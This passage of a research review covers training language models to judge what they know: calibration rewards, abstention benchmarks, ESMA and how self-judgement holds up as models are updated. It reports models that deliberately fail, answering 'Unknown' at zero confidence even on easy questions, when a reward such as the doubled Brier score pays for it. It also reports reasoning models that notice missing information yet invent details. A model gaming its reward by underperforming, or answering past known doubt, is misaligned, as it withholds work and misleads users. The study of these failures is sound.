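Once a reward meets the first two conditions, there is a simple test for the third. At a confidence of zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one:

$$f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The Brier score alone fails because a right answer given at zero confidence scores −1, while a wrong answer at the same confidence scores 0. Adding one point for correctness brings both to 0, so the reward passes. If the developer then doubles the weight on the Brier score to improve calibration, the right answer scores −1 again and the reward fails. The logarithmic score fails with any fixed bonus for correctness unless the developer limits how extreme the stated confidence can be.

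With the doubled Brier score, an honest model earns on average

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

The expected score for an honest attempt is negative when p, the model's chance of being right, is below one half. On a question that the model has a 40% chance of getting right, it scores −0.08 points on average if it tries honestly and 0 if it fails on purpose. With the logarithmic score and a one-point bonus, failing on purpose scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

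Damani and colleagues had already tested the extreme case, training a model on the Brier score alone. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. But when they combined the logarithmic score with a reward for correctness on HotpotQA, they saw no such behavior, which suggested that the danger with this combined reward might be mostly theoretical.

Tan and colleagues found otherwise when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

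| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with the doubled Brier score produced 16% fewer right answers to easy questions and 54% fewer to hard ones than training for right answers only. A developer could easily miss this uneven drop if training also improved accuracy on other questions. The doubled Brier score did almost no harm on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, but it reduced accuracy to practically zero on the harder DeepMath set.

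The failing models often wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which looks like ordinary abstention. The doubled Brier score makes giving up the better choice when the chance of success is below 50%, just as a one-point penalty for errors does. Some developers might want a model to give up at that point. The DeepMath result is harder to defend, because the model gave up even on the easy group, where training only for right answers had produced 53% accuracy. Refusals may have spread from hard questions to easy ones here too.

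A reward that meets all three conditions removes the incentive to fail, but it doesn't guarantee that training will go well. One such reward left the model with only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

### One number for every error penalty

Rewards for confidence are closely related to the error penalties used to teach abstention. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, a penalty of t/(1 − t) sets the bar at t. A model that states a confidence of c is in effect offering to answer at every bar below c and to abstain at every bar above it. We can therefore score its answer at all the bars and add up the results, giving each bar a weight. With a weight of 2(1 − t), the totals are

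$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

$$g(c) = -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

These are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. Training on them is like training on every error penalty at once, without stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of this kind, apart from constants added to f and g.

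The choice of weights determines which mistakes about confidence lower the reward more. The table shows how much a model loses on average under RLCR's reward and two others from Tan and colleagues when it has a 50% chance of being right but misjudges this by 20 percentage points.

| Reward | Loss if it states 70% | Loss if it states 30% |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR's reward | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| One that leans towards overconfidence | 0.032 | 0.038 |
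| One that leans towards underconfidence | 0.055 | 0.032 |

A model that could report its chances exactly would state 50% under all three rewards, so the way a reward leans matters only because real models can't be that exact. In experiments with three small models, average confidence mostly shifted in the predicted direction. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where badly formatted responses distorted the results. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably choose a reward that leans towards underconfidence, since a doctor who double-checks a right answer loses only time.

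### Asking the model separately whether it knows

A model that judges its own answer can check the text for signs of error. Psychologists who study the feeling of knowing remove this aid by asking people about answers they haven't produced. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asking a model a question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" in one conversation and whether it knew the answer in another. Neither conversation included the response from the other.

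The training method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), rewards the two responses jointly.

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If a model has probability p of being right, it earns 2p on average by saying "yes", it knows the answer, and 1 by saying "no", so it should say "yes" when p is above 50%. Failing on purpose and saying "no" also earns 1. This is worse than honest effort when p is above 50% but equally good when p is below 50%, so the reward gives the model no reason to try on questions it will probably get wrong.

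Most training methods calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight to improve the result. Park and colleagues considered this a poor fit for a reward that depends on two separate conversations, so they used random search. In each round, they made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored every copy on both kinds of question, and moved the original towards the changes that had worked:

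$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ε for the random change in each of the N copies, F̂ for how far that copy scored above or below the average, and α for the step size.

One study trained five small open-weight models on TriviaQA and compared them with three leading commercial models of the time. It used type-2 d′ to measure how well a model's "I know" separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

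| Model | Type-2 d′ | Accuracy | Says it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 35.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA | 1.02 | 51.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | 85.2% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | 93.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 92.7% | 96.3% |

The other four small models started between 0.04 and 0.64 and ended between 0.89 and 0.94. Better recall doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the smallest model went from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by a point.

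The comparison with commercial models is less impressive than it looks. ESMA trained the small models on this kind of question. The commercial models made few errors, and some of those may reflect unclear questions or faulty reference answers. Developers have also since released stronger models. The table does show that one model can know far more than another and be no better at predicting which questions it will get wrong.

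### Yes-saying and familiarity

Gemini 3 Flash's statements about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 90.7% of questions, the highest figure in the experiment, but it would have scored 92.7% by saying "yes" every time. Type-2 d′ avoids this problem because it doesn't reward a general readiness to say "yes", so the gains from ESMA can't come from that alone. Park and colleagues also ranked the answers by the probability the model gave to "yes". With ESMA, AUROC for Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.60 to about 0.75, so the improvement wasn't confined to cases near the boundary between "yes" and "no".

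Familiarity is harder to rule out, because a model could say that it knows an answer whenever it recognises a name, as people did with familiar arithmetic problems. To control for this, the researchers used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from about 1% to 52%. They then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA, so the model was never trained to judge its knowledge of the invented events. Its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions still rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

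This shows that the model's judgement extended to facts it had only just learned, and that it wasn't relying on names familiar from pretraining. But fine-tuning on half of the questions would also have made those questions more familiar, so the model could have answered "yes" based on whether it recognised a question rather than whether it could recall the answer. A stricter test would include all the questions in fine-tuning but give answers to only half of them.

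### A number beside a flat answer

Training a model to give a well-calibrated confidence number doesn't necessarily change what it asserts. *Rewarding Doubt* trains only the number, which the model gives after finishing its answer, so the training can't change the answer. RLCR trains the answer too, but rewards it for being correct, regardless of how certain the wording sounds. A response can therefore state without hedging that a woman was born in 1931, then give a confidence of 40%. If someone copies the sentence without the number, their readers won't see that the model was unsure.

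People use confidence scores when they can see them. In a preliminary study by Kapoor and colleagues, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B. Participants agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high, provided the confidence was informative, and they largely ignored random scores. The scores mainly helped the weakest participants and had less effect on average accuracy. A developer can also hide answers below a chosen confidence, which works like the separate selector that Terven and colleagues trained.

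Park and colleagues tested more directly whether learned self-judgement affects what a model asserts. They asked the model the original question again and told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. ESMA had never trained the models on this instruction. Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose only from 60% to 67%. Unlike type-2 d′, this measure can improve simply because a model abstains more often. Still, the result suggests that training a model to judge its knowledge in one conversation can change what it asserts in another, at least when the prompt gives it the option to abstain.

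### Putting the doubt into the prose

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't tell the reader which claims to check. A biography marked "70% confident" may be right about a woman's profession and wrong about her birthplace. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method, LoVeC, that trains a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence, but few people would want to read a biography written that way.

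*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if a model writes "I estimate a 30% chance that she was born in Vienna", a reader who is later asked about her birthplace should give Vienna about a 30% chance. Over many such cases, answers given a 30% chance should be correct about 30% of the time. If the model had stated that she was born in Vienna, the reader would have been too confident.

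Band and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I am certain that" in longer answers. They then used RL to reward text that led a reader to calibrated answers. In both automated and human evaluations, the resulting model was about as accurate as models fine-tuned for factual accuracy and much better calibrated. The reward affects how the model words individual claims, because stating a doubtful fact without a hedge leads the reader to a bad forecast. It also depends on how readers interpret phrases such as "probably", which may vary.

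Guo and colleagues instead trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning, at the point where a fact seemed doubtful. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. If the model has probability p of being right, leaving out the marker pays when

$$5p - 2(1-p) > 3.5p$$

which means when p is above about 57%. Marking a doubt thus costs the model something when it turns out to be right, and this discourages it from marking everything.

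Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59%, leaving about four in ten unmarked. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because about 41% of the original model's responses didn't end with a clear answer line. Because the marker appears before the model reaches an answer, a system can stop there and look the fact up. However, a marker in the reasoning warns the reader only if the final answer repeats the doubt or the system displays the marker.

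## Whether learned self-monitoring transfers and lasts

A model that has learned to judge its own answers to trivia questions can still misjudge its answers to new trivia questions, to questions about other subjects, or to the same questions after further training has changed what it knows. Developers need its judgement to be accurate in all these cases, because users ask about many subjects and developers keep updating their models.

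Most studies train a model on part of a question set and test its self-monitoring on the rest, so they check only whether it transfers to new questions of the same kind. The better methods generally do well on this test, but a model could do well just by recognising which questions look hard.

### New subjects

Results get worse when the subject changes. Kadavath's predictor lost much of its calibration when moved from trivia to other tasks, and Terven's selector did well on TriviaQA but scored below zero on NQ-Open. Liu and colleagues describe early evidence from Cacioli that a model's confidence can be more informative in one subject than in another, even after allowing for how good the model is at each.

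*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about the scene around a robot. A question like "What colour is the sofa?" has an answer only if a sofa is in view, but models fine-tuned to abstain gave the same response to a question whatever the scene. Two simple classifiers that read only the question did as well as the fine-tuned models, so instead of self-monitoring, the models had probably learned which wordings usually went with abstention in their training data.

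### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered however much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give it and the dose is per kilogram. The model has to recognize that the question is missing information, which is a different skill from recognizing that it doesn't know a fact.

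The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. They used another model to count abstentions, which included any hedge, caveat or request for clarification, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers 88% of the time. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

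The researchers also tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published after each stage of training. SFT and preference training increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. This suggests that models learn to abstain on particular kinds of question more than they learn a general habit of checking whether they can answer.

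### Training for reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models from which they had been trained. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, even though writing out steps might be expected to help a model notice missing information. It fell even in mathematics, where the researchers had made problems unsolvable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on solvable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of unsolvable problems and got worse on another.

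Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of models and found that abstaining lagged further behind answering in the reasoning versions than in the ordinary ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for a robot, some of which the robot could not carry out. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% when it was unclear which object the user meant.

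The models often seem to detect the problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the written reasoning that were missing from the final answer. In Tsvilodub's experiments, the models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

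Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on a mixture of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. They rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had detected that information was missing. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by about 15 percentage points on average, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3. A reward without the penalty for extra reasoning also increased abstention. However, the test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so the results don't show that the improvement carries over to other kinds of question.

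These results all concern faulty questions. Reasoning can still help a model recall facts, as Calderon and colleagues found, and may help it judge whether it has recalled them correctly, though the evidence on that is thin. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which long reasoning made self-assessment worse, but that study tested only digit manipulation.

### A habit that later training suppresses

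Further training can make a model worse at declining unanswerable questions even when its internal activity still distinguishes them from answerable ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA questions and found that it became much worse at declining questions with false premises. It largely recovered after only 60 updates on data that included "I don't know" answers. A classifier trained on the original model's internal activity to tell answerable from unanswerable questions also worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining.

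The researchers then repaired the model by restoring the original values of parameters that mattered for abstaining but not for HotpotQA. They measured the difference between how often it refused unanswerable questions and how often it refused answerable ones. Averaged over five tests, this gap widened from 31 to 43 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, but on questions with false premises it narrowed from 23 to 18 points.

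Such quick recovery suggests that the training had suppressed a habit. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. But the five tests used questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models can monitor their own memory.

### Learning new facts

When a model learns a fact, it should start answering a question that it should previously have declined. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements of what they can answer keep up with what they learn. Before each trivia question, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly, and scored its judgement as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then fine-tuned seven models on trivia questions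 with their answers, and afterwards trained them to judge whether they could answer.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after facts | AUROC of judgement, before → after facts | AUROC after judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 0.824 |
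| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six the model's judgement of whether it could answer a question became a worse guide to which answers were right. Most of the drops were small, and the two smallest models' judgements were almost uninformative to begin with. The test questions were not in the training data, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning the expected form of answer. The 3-billion-parameter model more often said it couldn't answer questions that it would have got right, while the 32-billion-parameter model more often said it could answer questions that it got wrong.

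Training the judgement after the facts raised it above its starting point in every model and lowered accuracy by no more than one point (last column). This didn't work in a separate experiment, where two Llama 2 models learned to answer more questions correctly but their judgement stayed at chance even after training.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B harder, with five passes over 5,000 questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%, so the training also damaged the model's existing knowledge. On the held-out questions, the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.69 to 0.52, close to chance. Three repeat runs with a larger batch size averaged 0.63, so a complete collapse isn't the usual result.

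Signals that don't depend on the model's own judgement also got worse. The AUROC of the probability the model gave to its answer fell from 0.73 to 0.54, and agreement between sampled answers was hardly better. So a developer can't rely on switching to one of these signals after an update.

### Training the judgement as knowledge changes

Fu and colleagues designed a remedy with three stages. It stores new facts and the judgement in separate sets of added parameters.

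The first stage teaches facts by correcting the model's own answers. If the model writes that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was Charlotte Brontë, the researchers replace only the name and train only on the replacement. They save copies of the model as it learns.

The second stage trains the judgement on all the saved copies. For each copy, the right judgement is "yes" if that copy answers the question correctly and "no" otherwise. A question that the model gets wrong in the early copies and right in the later ones therefore appears with both labels. The loss is

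$$L(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{|Q|\,(T+1)}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log P_{\kappa_t,\varphi}\big(Y_t(q)\mid q\big)$$

Q is the set of questions, κ<sub>t</sub> is the set of fact parameters of copy t, and Y<sub>t</sub>(q) is the right judgement on question q for that copy. Training changes only the judgement parameters, φ.

The third stage uses RL. The model reasons briefly, says whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. On a question labelled answerable, a right answer earns 2 points and declining loses 1. On one labelled unanswerable, a wrong answer loses 2 points and declining with a good explanation earns 0.5. If the model's answer is right exactly when the label is "answerable", and p is the probability of that, answering is better when

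$$2p - 2(1-p) > -p + 0.5(1-p)$$

which means when p is above about 45%. The reward thus leans slightly towards answering. The table shows the results on held-out questions. A false "yes" means saying it can answer a question that it gets wrong, and a false "no" means saying it can't answer one that it gets right.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | AUROC | False "yes" | False "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
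| After corrected answers | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After judgement training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After RL | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The gentler way of teaching facts preserved accuracy but still harmed the model's judgement of what it could answer, and most of the improvement came from training that judgement directly. Even the finished model said it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. An existing method, EliCal, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model without teaching it any facts, though its accuracy was lower. The remedy is therefore mainly a way to preserve good judgement when a model is updated.

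To see how long the judgement lasts, Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts, one after another. They kept one version of the judgement fixed after the first batch and retrained another after each batch.

| Facts taught | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, retrained | False "yes", fixed | False "yes", retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Two batches | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
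| Three batches | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

After three batches, the fixed judgement still ranked questions fairly well, but it produced "yes" far too often. A developer could correct much of that by raising the cut-off. The parameter changes probably disturbed the judgement directly. Learning or forgetting the answers was not the main cause, because the model's accuracy on these held-out questions changed by only about two points between batches.

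Without further training, the remedy also raised AUROC on other question sets, from 0.77 to 0.81 on SelfAware (which includes unanswerable questions), from 0.67 to 0.73 on Natural Questions and from 0.60 to 0.64 on WebQuestions. But when the researchers ran the whole procedure on Natural Questions instead of TriviaQA, AUROC on held-out questions rose only from 0.629 to 0.647. In a separate comparison, correcting only the wrong part of each answer lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 79.8% to 65.3%, though ordinary SFT lowered it further, to 36.8%.

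### A signal of knowledge or a sense of difficulty

Self-monitoring may transfer well because the model uses some signal of its own knowledge, or because it has learned which kinds of question look hard. The robot experiment supports the second explanation, because classifiers given only the words did equally well. The transfer between sets of trivia questions is consistent with both, since obscure topics look much the same in any set. Park's experiment with invented facts is somewhat better evidence for a signal of knowledge, although the model might have recognised questions it had seen before.

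Fu and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they kept the questions the same and added a short text before each one. They removed any text that contained the answer. The table gives the trained judgement's average score on 1,460 questions, where 0 is a certain "no" and 1 is a certain "yes".

| Text before the question | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
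| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| True related sentence | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| False related sentence | 0.77 | 39.7% |

The questions didn't change, so a sense of how hard each one looks can't explain these differences. But the model's confidence didn't accurately reflect its memory either. Unrelated words made the model much less confident without reducing its accuracy, and false sentences made it more confident while its accuracy fell slightly. Similarly, wrong letters strengthened the feeling of knowing in Koriat's students.

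The researchers also found 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The average score was 0.41 where its wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. This too suggests that the judgement responds to how strongly the model favours one answer, which usually goes with knowing the answer but doesn't here. However, questions with a tempting wrong answer may also look easy, so the judgement could still reflect how difficult a question seems.

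The most plausible explanation is therefore that the model uses a mixture of clues from the question, the surrounding text and probably its own attempt at retrieval. These clues are reliable only when they usually accompany knowledge. Fu and colleagues caution that their training rewards correct judgements and neither reproduces nor confirms the process Koriat proposed for people. They also didn't run these tests on the model before training, so they can't tell whether training created its sensitivity to such clues or only preserved it.

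### How released models behave

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, and the total is scaled so that 100 is perfect. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67.

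The table shows three models with both an accuracy and a net score. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of wrong answers. The model declined or only partly answered the questions that it got neither right nor wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April, version 1) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September, version 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
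| Claude Fable 5.2 (December, version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the last row probably understates the progress. Wrong answers halved between the two Claude models while the share of declined or partial answers stayed the same, so much of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. Self-monitoring may have improved too. Of the questions it didn't get right, Fable 5.1 declined or partly answered about 27%, while Fable 5.2 did so for about 43% and still answered more than half wrongly.

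A net score of 67 also depends on a mild penalty of 1 point per error. With a penalty of 3 points, one of those Kalai and colleagues used, the same answers would score 43 points per hundred questions. With their higher penalty of 9, the answers would score −29, well below the 0 that a model would score by always abstaining. Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if the prompt stated the penalty.

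Google's Gemini 4 models are more cautious. Two of them each gave a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. Neither can have got more than about 66% of all questions right, because its net score would then have put it in the top three. So each must have declined or only partly answered roughly a third of the questions or more. A low rate isn't impressive by itself, since the lowest in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined most questions.

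Versions of the same model can also differ in how readily they answer. Anthropic reports that on factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. The newer version seems to answer at lower confidence, while being about as good at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

The public documents rarely reveal which training produced these differences, and some give few details even about the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on an internal hallucination benchmark, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Outsiders could trace OLMo 3's caution to particular stages of training, but they cannot tell how much of the recent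 improvement in the leading commercial models comes from penalties for errors, training in stated confidence or greater factual knowledge.
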